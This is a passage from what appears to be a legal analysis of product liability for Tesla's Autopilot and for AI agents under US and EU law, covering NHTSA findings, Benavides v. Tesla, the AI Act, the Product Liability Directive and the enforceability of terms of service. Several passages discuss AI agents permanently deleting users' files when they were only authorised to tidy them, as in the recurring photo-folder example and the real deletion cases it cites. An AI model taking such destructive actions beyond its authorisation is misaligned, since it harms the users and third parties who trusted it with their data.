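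Many of the drivers had time to react. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives timings for 109 frontal collisions, and in 59 of them an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on braking, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

Attentive drivers usually avoid crashing, so any set of crashes will include many inattentive drivers, and these figures alone do not prove that Autopilot made drivers inattentive. NHTSA's better evidence is that the drivers had met Tesla's requirements for engagement, and that other carmakers had designed their systems differently. If a Tesla driver tried to adjust the steering, Autosteer resisted and then switched off. Competing systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. Tesla's design therefore discouraged drivers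 from taking part in the driving they were supposed to supervise.

NHTSA called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak checks on the driver with such a capable system. It concluded that the gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes".

The investigation did not establish whether cars on Autopilot crashed more often than others. Tesla mostly received crash data when an airbag or similar device went off, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that police report. Even if Autopilot prevented more crashes than it caused, as Tesla could still argue, that would not explain why the company's checks on drivers had to be weaker than its competitors'.

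### The recall and its defaults

In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all it had built for the American market. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) conceded that the company's controls "may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse". It also stated that Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and that the driver was still "the operator of the vehicle".

Tesla's remedy was an over-the-air software update that enlarged the alerts on some models, checked drivers more closely just after they turned on Autopilot, and suspended repeat offenders from using it for a week. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that almost 99% of the cars had received the update by January 2026. But the update did not confine Autopilot to highways. On other roads, it only made the attention checks stricter as the car approached traffic lights and similar controls.

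NHTSA began to doubt the remedy within months. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) announced an investigation into whether the recall had worked, opened on the same day the agency closed the main investigation. NHTSA had already identified 20 crashes involving updated cars, though that number is hard to interpret without knowing how far those cars had driven on Autopilot. It also tested cars with the cabin camera covered, and testers could not detect any difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

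One part of Tesla's remedy was an optional setting that switched off Autosteer and cruise control together. Without it, cruise control could stay on when a driver accidentally overrode Autosteer, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering. In *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), NHTSA objected that the setting was off by default in cars already on the road and that drivers could change it while moving. Tesla had told drivers that they had to take over immediately in this situation, but they had to find the menu option that would help them notice it. NHTSA does not appear to have closed this inquiry by early December 2026.

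NHTSA is also investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more ambitious system. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the agency expanded one inquiry to about 3.2 million vehicles in March 2026 and moved it to the stage that typically precedes a recall. A separate investigation concerns more than 50 reports of traffic violations.

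### Limits on where a system works are not enough

Ford had already done part of what the NTSB asked of Tesla. Its BlueCruise system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel only on highways that Ford approved in advance. Even so, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at highway speed in fatal crashes in San Antonio and Philadelphia (NTSB, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, 2026).

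The NTSB found that overreliance on automation contributed to both crashes, and recommended that Ford improve its monitoring of drivers and reduce excessive speeding. It also asked the Department of Transportation to issue guidelines on partial automation, including maximum operating speeds and designs that keep drivers engaged. Limiting the roads where Autopilot can operate would have prevented its use on the road in Delray Beach, but such a limit can't make drivers pay attention where the system is allowed.

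### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. This account comes from 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report based on Electrek's coverage.

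Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he wasn't looking at the road. That was a strong argument about causation, because a driver who presses the accelerator has partly taken over from the system. But McGee said he had expected the car to brake for obstacles, and the crash happened on a road with a junction, outside the conditions Tesla had designed Autopilot for.

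In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33% responsible, which made its share of the compensatory damages about $43 million of roughly $129 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

Tesla's warnings did not prevent a verdict against it, and McGee's obvious carelessness only reduced Tesla's share of the compensation, as is usual when misuse is foreseeable. The punitive damages suggest that the jury objected to Tesla's conduct as well as the design, since such awards are meant to punish.

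Tesla has appealed. In July 2026 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. They argued that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's $43 million share of the compensatory damages, the punitive award would fall to about $129 million. The appeal still appeared to be undecided in early December.

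An appeals ruling would be more useful to other courts than the verdict, because a jury's decision does not bind them. Settlements provide even less guidance, and Tesla settled another suit over an Autopilot death in September, according to Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026).

### The names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

NHTSA had criticised the name "Autopilot" because it suggested that the driver was not in control. Other carmakers used words such as "assist" or "team". California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses carmakers and dealers, took Tesla to an administrative hearing over its marketing.

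At the hearing, Tesla's lawyer said the company had "clearly and consistently" explained that the cars required supervision (Insurance Journal, *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold*, 2025). The judge still found the name "Autopilot" misleading and placed it in "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers" (quoted in Electrek, *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing*, 2026). Tesla's explanations may have been accurate, but a buyer sees the name first and may never open the manual.

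The California DMV announced in December 2025 that it had adopted the judge's findings, which also covered the name "Full Self-Driving Capability" (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days, but the DMV instead gave the company 60 days to address its use of the name "Autopilot". Tesla stopped using the name in its California marketing and avoided the suspension, according to the DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*.

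Tesla changed its marketing because of the threat to its licence, but customers who want money back have had less success. On 16 October 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an order that had let California customers sue as a class over Tesla's self-driving claims, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The customers have asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Tesla Drivers Urge Full 9th Circ. To Save False Ad Class*.

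### How well the comparison fits AI agents

A driver whose car has steered well for half an hour may stop checking it, much as Anthropic's testers blocked fewer dangerous commands late in their sessions. In both cases, the company relies on a person to supervise its product, but the product makes that person less attentive, so more alerts and permission prompts are weak remedies.

Most of an agent's actions can wait, so its maker can build in delays that a carmaker can't. An agent can postpone emptying a folder until the next morning without endangering anyone, but a car at 69 miles an hour can't safely stop in its lane while the driver reads a message. This makes it harder to excuse a design that relies on the user to interrupt a deletion within seconds.

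The legal comparison is weaker. *Benavides* involved death and physical injury, so the economic loss rule did not arise, and no liability cap could have bound the two victims because they had no contract with Tesla. A customer whose AI agent deletes her photographs faces both obstacles. The verdict is a better guide to what might happen if an agent controlling machinery injured a bystander.

Regulators also have much more power over cars than over AI agents. NHTSA can require carmakers to report crashes and hand over data, and it can order a recall. No American agency has a comparable recall power over AI agents in general. An AI company could update its product as quickly as Tesla did, but it can usually decide whether an update is needed. Even with NHTSA's powers, more than seven years passed between the Williston crash and the recall, and few AI agents will stay the same for even one year.

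Limits on operating conditions are harder to write for agents, because people use them for so many tasks. A carmaker can use a map to check whether a road is a highway, but an agent's maker has no similar way to check which files somebody would miss. Some conditions are still easy to detect. Software can check whether a folder has version control, so a maker could block unsupervised edits in folders without it, instead of only stating the restriction in the manual, as Tesla did. Like Ford's restriction to approved highways, this would remove only some of the danger, because an agent may be able to delete the saved history too.

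## Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse in EU law

Tesla's manual restricted Autopilot to highways, but no American regulation required the car's software to do the same. Before putting some AI systems on sale in the European Union (EU), their makers will have to plan for customers who ignore the manual. That duty comes from the AI Act, which regulates companies that build or use AI systems. The new Product Liability Directive determines when a maker must pay for harm from a defective product, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of software and connected devices.

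### Purpose and misuse in the AI Act

Article 3 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines a system's intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider". The evidence for that purpose is the provider's instructions, technical documents and "promotional or sales materials and statements", according to the text reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*. A company that advertises its chatbot as "the tax adviser in your pocket" therefore helps make tax advice part of the chatbot's intended purpose, even if its terms disclaim such advice.

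Reasonably foreseeable misuse is a use outside the intended purpose that "may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The reference to other systems matters for agents, which read websites and exchange messages with other companies' software.

White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) says this definition leaves unclear whether the provider, the customer or somebody else determines the purpose. This criticism seems overstated, because the definition of intended purpose names the provider. But another company can sometimes take over the provider's legal role, and then that company's intentions count instead.

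### Duties for high-risk systems

The duty to plan for misuse applies only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list of uses in eight areas, including recruitment, education, credit and policing. AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts, is also high-risk.

Suppose a company sells a system that ranks job applicants, and intends recruiters to read every application before rejecting anyone. The company can easily predict that a recruiter with 400 applications will read the top twenty and reject the rest. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the company to evaluate the risks that both the intended use and this shortcut pose to people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

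Article 9 also sets an order for dealing with risks. The provider must first reduce them through design as far as is technically feasible, then add controls for those that remain, and give customers information and, where appropriate, training. The company should therefore consider removing a "reject all others" button before it writes a warning about it. It must also consider the knowledge and experience it can expect its customers to have.

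The drafting is a little unclear about whether providers must reduce the risks of misuse. The clause requiring safety measures mentions only the risks of intended use, while a later paragraph requires providers to reduce all the risks they have evaluated. Misuse is probably covered, since there would be little reason to evaluate its risks and then ignore them.

Article 13 requires the instructions to describe foreseeable misuse that could create such risks. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, override it, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A provider that knew how few dangerous commands Anthropic's testers had blocked would be unlikely to satisfy Article 14 with approval prompts alone.

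The Act also places duties on the customer. It calls a company that uses an AI system in its work a deployer, and Article 26 requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This divides responsibility more fairly than most terms of service do, because the provider has to make proper checking possible before the customer has to do it.

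These duties would not have protected the family photographs. Tidying a folder is not on the list of high-risk uses, and Article 9 covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. An agent can delete ten years of pictures without affecting any of these.

### What applies now

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the AI Omnibus. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

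The delay occurred partly because the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The AI Act's first eight prohibitions |
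| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other AI Act rules, and enforcement against providers of general-purpose models |
| 11 September 2026 | The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting |
| 2 December 2026 | The AI Act's ban on systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
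| 9 December 2026 | The Product Liability Directive, for products placed on the market after this date |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for the listed high-risk uses |
| 11 December 2027 | The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many different tasks. Providers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules (Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026)). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes the Commission's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for details of recent safety incidents, including how the companies changed their safety practices afterwards. But the rules on large-scale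 risks are poorly suited to ordinary accidents, such as a customer losing a folder.

### Whether terms can exclude high-risk uses

A general-purpose assistant can rank job applicants, mark exams and assess loan applications, all of which are on the high-risk list. A provider might hope to avoid the high-risk duties by forbidding these uses in its terms.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents its system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion in the terms is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote the excluded use. The provider has to describe any limits clearly "across all materials".

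Suppose a company's usage policy forbids using its assistant to screen job applicants, while its website promises to help managers "shortlist candidates in minutes". Under the draft, the assistant is high-risk despite the policy. The company could delete the slogan, or keep it and meet the duties for high-risk systems.

Two law firms disagree about how many products this would affect. In *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), DLA Piper reads the draft as presuming that broadly marketed systems are high-risk, and notes that many providers openly promote theirs for recruitment and public-sector decisions. PLMJ, a Portuguese firm, thinks the Commission would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk only in limited cases. DLA Piper's reading seems closer to the draft. A modern assistant can plausibly do most of the listed tasks, so a provider that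 advertises it for everything and excludes nothing would meet the Commission's conditions for treating it as high-risk.

PLMJ's stronger point is that the draft blurs the line between intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. The legislators defined the two separately and tied intended purpose to what the provider specifies. If a foreseeable use can become part of that purpose because the provider failed to exclude it, fewer uses count as misuse. In the Commission's favour, providers write all the documents that define the purpose. Without a rule like this, a company could sell a recruitment tool to personnel departments across Europe and avoid the duties by including a one-sentence disclaimer that few customers would read.

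The European Commission also states that a provider cannot escape high-risk status simply by requiring human review, and that human involvement cannot change a system's purpose. Under the draft, Microsoft's rule that people must oversee Copilot's most serious decisions would not count as an exclusion, because it allows the use on a condition.

If one agent extracts facts from applications, a second scores them and a third arranges interviews, the Commission would assess the combination as a single system, so splitting the work between agents would not avoid the duties. But software that only removes duplicate applications or schedules interviews may qualify for an exemption for narrow or preparatory tasks.

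However, under the draft, a provider's documents must be consistent, but its software need not block the excluded use. A company could remove recruitment from its advertising, forbid it in every document, and still sell an assistant that ranks any job applications a customer uploads. If that exclusion succeeds, the assistant is not high-risk, so Article 9 does not require its provider to plan for customers who ignore the exclusion. The AI Act's duty to consider misuse therefore does not cover the use of a general assistant for a high-risk task that its terms forbid, which is one of the most predictable kinds of misuse.

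The draft guidelines may still change. The European Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. Its help page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still describes them as a draft, and the Commission did not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. Even once adopted, the guidelines will not bind the courts.

### When the customer becomes the provider

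If an exclusion succeeds, the high-risk duties may pass to the customer. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk takes on the provider's duties for it.

CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives the example of an employer that uses Copilot to screen job applicants after Microsoft has forbidden that use. The employer could become the provider of a high-risk system without realising it. Scannell, of the law firm William Fry, says these provisions are potentially a "massive time bomb".

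The employer would need a risk-management system and technical documentation for software that another company built. The original provider normally has to supply information that helps with this, but Article 25 releases a provider from this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A clear prohibition can therefore leave the employer with the provider's duties but without the documents it needs to fulfil them.

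It is debatable whether merely using an assistant counts as changing its purpose. Article 25 refers to modifying the purpose, which suggests something more deliberate than a manager uploading a few CVs. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on this article, and it will need to explain in them when an employee's unauthorised use makes the company a provider.

DLA Piper writes that the user of a multi-purpose tool defines its intended purpose, but this is hard to reconcile with Article 3, which refers to the provider's intention. The better view is that intended purpose depends first on the provider's materials. If Microsoft had promoted Copilot for screening applicants, Copilot would already be high-risk, and an employer who used it that way would not have changed its intended purpose. Microsoft would have the provider's duties and the employer only the lighter duties of a deployer,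 so the wording of an advertisement could determine which company has the heavier duties.

### Prohibited uses

The AI Act bans some practices outright, and since 2 December 2026 the ban has covered generating the kind of intimate images that Grok's users made from strangers' photographs. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, explains that the new rules prohibit AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent or material depicting child sexual abuse. The rules cover both placing such a system on the market and using it. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives "nudification" apps as an example.

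A provider therefore can't answer a regulator only by pointing to the user who typed the request, as Elon Musk did in January. The harder cases will involve general image generators that refuse most but not all such requests.

In its February 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices, the Commission expects providers to exclude prohibited uses in their terms and to build in feasible and proportionate safeguards against foreseeable misuse. The guidelines cover only the first eight prohibitions, but if the Commission applied the same approach to intimate images, xAI would need both a rule in its terms and a working block. Companies that engage in prohibited practices risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

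### The Product Liability Directive

Regulators enforce the AI Act, but the fines they impose do not compensate customers. People can seek compensation under the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It replaces a 1985 directive that did not mention software, and it holds makers liable for defective products even if they were not careless.

The EU Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet (IAPP, *EU Product Liability Directive 101*, 2024). It excludes free and open-source software unless someone supplies it commercially. American courts have not settled whether software is a product.

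The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* lists three kinds of damage for which individuals can claim compensation under the directive: injury or death (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Purely financial harm is not included, so someone who pays a tax penalty after following a chatbot's bad advice would have to rely on another law.

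A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including how the maker presented the product and its reasonably foreseeable use. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* shows that the Commission's 2022 proposal referred to "reasonably foreseeable use and misuse". The final article omits "and misuse", but the directive's introductory recitals largely restore its meaning. Under these recitals, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the mistakes of a machine operator who stops concentrating. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not have the force of an article, so a maker could still argue that the omission matters.

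The recitals also state that a warning alone cannot make a defective product safe. American courts have held similarly for designs that a maker could reasonably improve.

Injured people still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once they have presented a plausible case, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows they are likely. The maker can try to rebut each presumption.

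Article 15 bars makers from limiting or excluding this liability by contract. A $100 cap would therefore have no effect on a valid claim under the directive, whereas a court applying unfair-terms law must first assess whether the clause is unfair.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. They may not make the rules stricter or more lenient unless the directive allows it. The deadline matters to customers because an EU directive does not normally give one private party rights against another until a country has passed its own law. Someone who loses files in a country that misses the deadline may have to wait for that law or try to claim compensation from the state.

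It may also be hard to tell when a maker placed an agent on the market, because the company may update it every week. The directive treats a substantially modified product as a new one for some purposes, so a major update after 9 December could bring an older agent under the new rules. A subscriber who joined in 2025 and has received only small updates has a weaker case that the new rules apply.

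### The photo folder under EU law

If the owner of the photographs lives in an EU country that has passed the law on time, and she installs the agent in January 2027, her position is much better than it would be in the United States. The directive's recitals give files deleted from a hard drive as an example of damage, so she does not have to persuade a judge that her pictures are property separate from the product. The cap in the terms does not apply, and her brother can claim for his photographs too.

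She still has to show a defect. The maker might argue that the directive is about safety, not quality, and that an agent that mistakes photographs for duplicates is bad at tidying but not unsafe. That argument would be good if the agent had put pictures in the wrong folders, but it is weak when the agent has permanently deleted them, because the directive treats lost data as a harm that products should not cause.

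Turning off the permission prompts would probably not defeat her claim. The maker advertised the agent for this chore and supplied the setting that turns the prompts off, and a customer who stops paying attention after weeks of harmless prompts resembles the machine operator in the recitals. She could also ask the court to order the maker to disclose how often its agent deletes files that customers wanted, which she had no way to find out when she chose her settings.

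The maker could ask the court to reduce the award because she had no backup and had switched off a safeguard. If a recovery firm charged €800 and the court found her 25% responsible, she would receive €600.

The bigger problem is valuing the remaining photographs. The directive covers material losses, including the cost of restoring data, but leaves compensation for non-material losses to national law. If no firm can recover the photographs, she may have no restoration cost to claim, and some countries will award little or nothing for their sentimental value. If she had kept a free backup, she would probably have no material loss.

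The directive also excludes data that people use for professional purposes, even if they also use it privately. The rule for physical property excludes only things used exclusively for work. A potter who keeps pictures of her bowls among her family photographs and also posts those pictures on her shop's website could claim for a laptop she uses both privately and for work, but not for the pictures.

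This exclusion would rule out claims in most of the known deletion cases. William Baude's lecture notes, PocketOS's business records and the executives' details in Jason Lemkin's database were all professional data. Legislators wanted to avoid too many lawsuits, and a large company can negotiate its contract or buy insurance. That reasoning is much less convincing for a freelance translator who pays $20 a month and has to accept the standard terms.

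### Secure by default

From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act requires makers to sell products with digital elements in a "secure by default configuration" and to let users reset them to their original state. A maker and a business customer can agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. The Act covers programs that people install, such as desktop agents, and the maker's online services that those programs need to work. It usually does not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website.

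Manufacturers must also assess security risks based on the product's intended purpose and foreseeable use, and tell users about foreseeable misuse that could create significant risks. The Commission has published practical guidance for manufacturers (European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*).

The Act is mainly about attackers, so it fits prompt injection better than an agent's own mistakes. Codex's standard setup, which gives commands no network access, is a good example of a secure default because it makes it hard for a malicious instruction hidden in a project to send data out. An agent that shipped with full access to the user's files and email would be much harder to defend.

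A dispute over Claude Code's auto mode would be more interesting. A regulator could object that Anthropic had removed a human check by default, but Anthropic could reply that its automatic reviewer blocked dangerous commands far more often than its human testers did. If the purpose of a secure default is to stop harmful actions, the automatic reviewer may be the better default, though combining it with a recycle bin would be better still.

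The secure-by-default rule would do little to help the owner of the photographs, because she switched off prompts that were on by default. She might have more success with the Act's requirement that makers protect data against changes the user has not authorised, since she authorised the agent to tidy but not to delete anything permanently. If a court accepted that the maker had broken this requirement, and that the requirement was meant to prevent losses like hers, the Product Liability Directive would require the court to presume that the agent was defective.

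## When courts and regulators disregard a disclaimer

The EU's Product Liability Directive stops makers from excluding liability by contract, but many complaints about AI products fall outside it. In those cases, how far a provider's terms protect it depends on whether the customer agreed to them, whether a court will enforce the relevant clause, whether the person harmed had a contract with the provider, and whether the complaint comes from a regulator, which never accepted any terms.

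### Whether the user agreed to the terms

Online terms bind a user only if the website gave enough notice of them. In *Godun v. JustAnswer* (2025), the Ninth Circuit applied California's test, which requires reasonably conspicuous notice and an action by the user that clearly shows agreement. JustAnswer had linked to its terms when customers signed up, but the court found that the customers had not formed a contract with the company.

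A company can usually pass this test by making customers tick a box marked "I agree". *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, by the American law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, explains that many companies avoid this because it slows visitors down. Instead, they put a link to the terms near the sign-up button or at the bottom of the page.

xAI lost two rulings over such a link in 2026. In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a user accused Grok of disclosing private information, and xAI asked to move the case to Texas, as its terms required. Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused on 13 August, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid*. The notice on Grok's sign-up page was in grey and white on black, below a line for people who already had an account. A new user had no reason to read past that line, as Goldman, in *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed*, explains. The chat screen had a notice too, but it was at the bottom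 of the page, under a lot of empty space.

On 22 October another judge adopted this reasoning in *Rose v. X.AI*. Devin Rose paid $30 for a month of SuperGrok and complains that xAI kept renewing the subscription. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026), the judge refused to send his claim to arbitration but did not rule on whether the renewals were deceptive.

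These rulings concern where a dispute is heard, not how much the company must pay. But a liability cap and an indemnity depend on the same agreement, so they should fail too if a user never accepted the terms. The user would still have to prove a claim that doesn't rely on the contract.

xAI could fix the problem cheaply. Goldman suggests putting the notice above the sign-up buttons or requiring a second click. Roblox, the gaming platform, told new users beside the button that by clicking "Sign Up" they accepted its terms, "including the arbitration clause", and a court held that this was enough, according to the National Law Review.

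A notice at the bottom of ChatGPT's homepage states that people who message the chatbot agree to OpenAI's terms. Frankfurt Kurnit doubts that the notice binds everyone, because a visitor can type a question and send it without looking down. OpenAI has a better argument against account holders if they saw a clearer notice when they signed up.

AI companies often revise their terms, and the new versions may not bind existing users. KQED reports that one plaintiff in a lawsuit over sexualised Grok images had opened his account in March 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to future versions. Even ticking a box may not bind users. In *Trimble v. Entrata* (2026), which Goldman also discusses, tenants had ticked a box to pay their rent online, but a federal appeals court refused to enforce the arbitration clause because the company could change it at any time without telling them.

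### Whether the clause is valid

A customer who did agree can still argue that a clause is unconscionable, which roughly means too unfair to enforce. American courts usually look for unfairness both in how the parties made the contract and in what it contains. A customer who must accept a long standard form or go without the product has some evidence that the contract was made unfairly. In California, the more one-sided the clause, the less unfairness the customer must show in how the company obtained her agreement.

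In *Lhotka v. Geographic Expeditions* (2010), a California appeals court refused to enforce a travel company's arbitration agreement, partly because the contract capped compensation at the price of the trip and made customers cover the company's legal costs for certain claims. Jason Lhotka had died of altitude sickness on Kilimanjaro, and his mother sued the company.

The owner of the lost photographs faces a similar cap and indemnity. But her loss is much less serious than a death, and a judge might think a low cap reasonable for a cheap subscription. Her brother's possible claim makes the indemnity easier to challenge, because she could owe an unlimited amount for the maker's own mistake.

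California also bars companies from contracting out of liability for fraud or deliberate injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that this ban covers caps on liability as well as complete exclusions. The rule would help customers if a provider knowingly shipped an agent to harm them, but it doesn't help someone whose agent deleted the wrong folder by accident.

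Nearly all American states have adopted most of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that covers sales of goods. Under section 2-719, a seller can exclude consequential damages, the further losses that a faulty product causes, unless the exclusion is unconscionable. Courts presume that an exclusion is unconscionable if a consumer product injures someone, but not if the loss is commercial. Losing family photographs is neither a bodily injury nor a commercial loss, so their owner would have to prove that the exclusion was unconscionable. She would also have to persuade the court to apply a law about goods to a software subscription, which some courts do only by analogy.

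Under the same code, the words "as is" can cancel the unwritten promise of ordinary quality, but not normally a specific promise the seller has made. If a maker advertised that its agent "never deletes a file without asking", a general disclaimer would not automatically cancel that promise. The maker might instead rely on a clause stating that the written contract is the whole agreement, which can keep an advertisement out of a contract dispute.

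European consumers have stronger protection. Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a standard clause does not bind consumers if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to their disadvantage. The directive lists terms that may be unfair, including limits on liability for death or injury and inappropriate limits on consumers' rights when a company performs badly. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012) that national judges may not rewrite an unfair clause. A judge who found a $100 cap unfair could not raise it to $1,000, so companies have a reason to set a defensible cap from the start.

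A 2019 EU directive on digital content and services also makes "as is" clauses nearly useless against consumers. The service must be fit for its normal purposes unless the company told the consumer exactly how it falls short and the consumer separately accepted that. A general clause in the terms doesn't meet either condition.

In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 applies a similar fairness test and prevents traders from excluding liability for death or injury caused by negligence. It also requires a trader to repair the damage or pay compensation if digital content it supplied damages the consumer's device or other digital content, and reasonable care would have prevented this. If the owner of the photo folder lived in London, she could argue that an agent made with reasonable care would have used the recycle bin. The maker could rely on its exclusion of liability only if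 a court considered it fair.

### Business customers

Courts give commercial customers less protection because they assume that these customers can read and negotiate a contract, buy insurance or choose another supplier. In *M.A. Mortenson v. Timberline Software* (2000), a construction company used a program to prepare a bid, and a bug made the bid $1.95 million too low. The licence limited compensation to the price of the software. The Supreme Court of Washington enforced this limit, although Timberline had already sent a corrected version to some other customers.

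An English case with similar facts ended differently. In the 1990s, software from ICL overstated the population of St Albans, and the council set its local tax too low. ICL's contract capped its liability at £100,000. The courts refused to apply the cap because it was unreasonable under a 1977 law that also protects business customers who contract on standard terms. They took into account that ICL was insured for £50 million and could bear the loss better than the council.

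The assumption about business customers poorly fits a freelance translator who subscribes on standard terms. The EU's unfair-terms directive protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, so she would depend on whatever protection her own country gives small businesses. In the United States she could argue that the terms are unconscionable, but courts are less sympathetic when the loss is commercial.

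### People who never agreed

A contract generally binds only the people who made it. If an AI agent sends a customer's private letters to a stranger, the person who wrote them to the customer never agreed to check the agent's work or to limit damages to $100. The customer's agreement to indemnify the provider may determine who finally pays, but it does not defeat the letter writer's claim.

In *Starbuck v. Google*, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued over answers in which Google's chatbot Bard allegedly linked him to sexual assaults and a white supremacist. His complaint is about what Bard told other people, and their acceptance of Google's terms cannot waive his rights. On 24 July 2026 a Delaware judge allowed the case to continue under ordinary defamation law, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The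 judge has not decided whether Google is liable.

Providers sometimes try to apply their terms to outsiders. When Texas parents sued over Character.AI's chatbots, Google and the app's founders argued that the parents had to go to arbitration even though the parents had not signed the terms (MLex's *Lawsuit against Character.AI in Texas should be sent to arbitration, Google argues* (2025)). The parents replied that the arbitration clause could not bind children either. An arbitrator later found that the clause did not cover one child's claims, according to that plaintiff, and a judge let those claims proceed in court (Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025)).

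A person depicted in an AI image may have accepted the provider's terms for an unrelated reason. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued xAI in New York over sexualised Grok images of her. xAI then sued her in Texas, alleging that the New York suit broke its terms. Her lawyers called this "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* (2026). If xAI's approach succeeded, a victim with an account could have fewer choices of where to sue than one without, even though anyone could have made the same image of either.

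### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is about a small airline refund. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. It replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled, but linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied for the reduction and did not get it.

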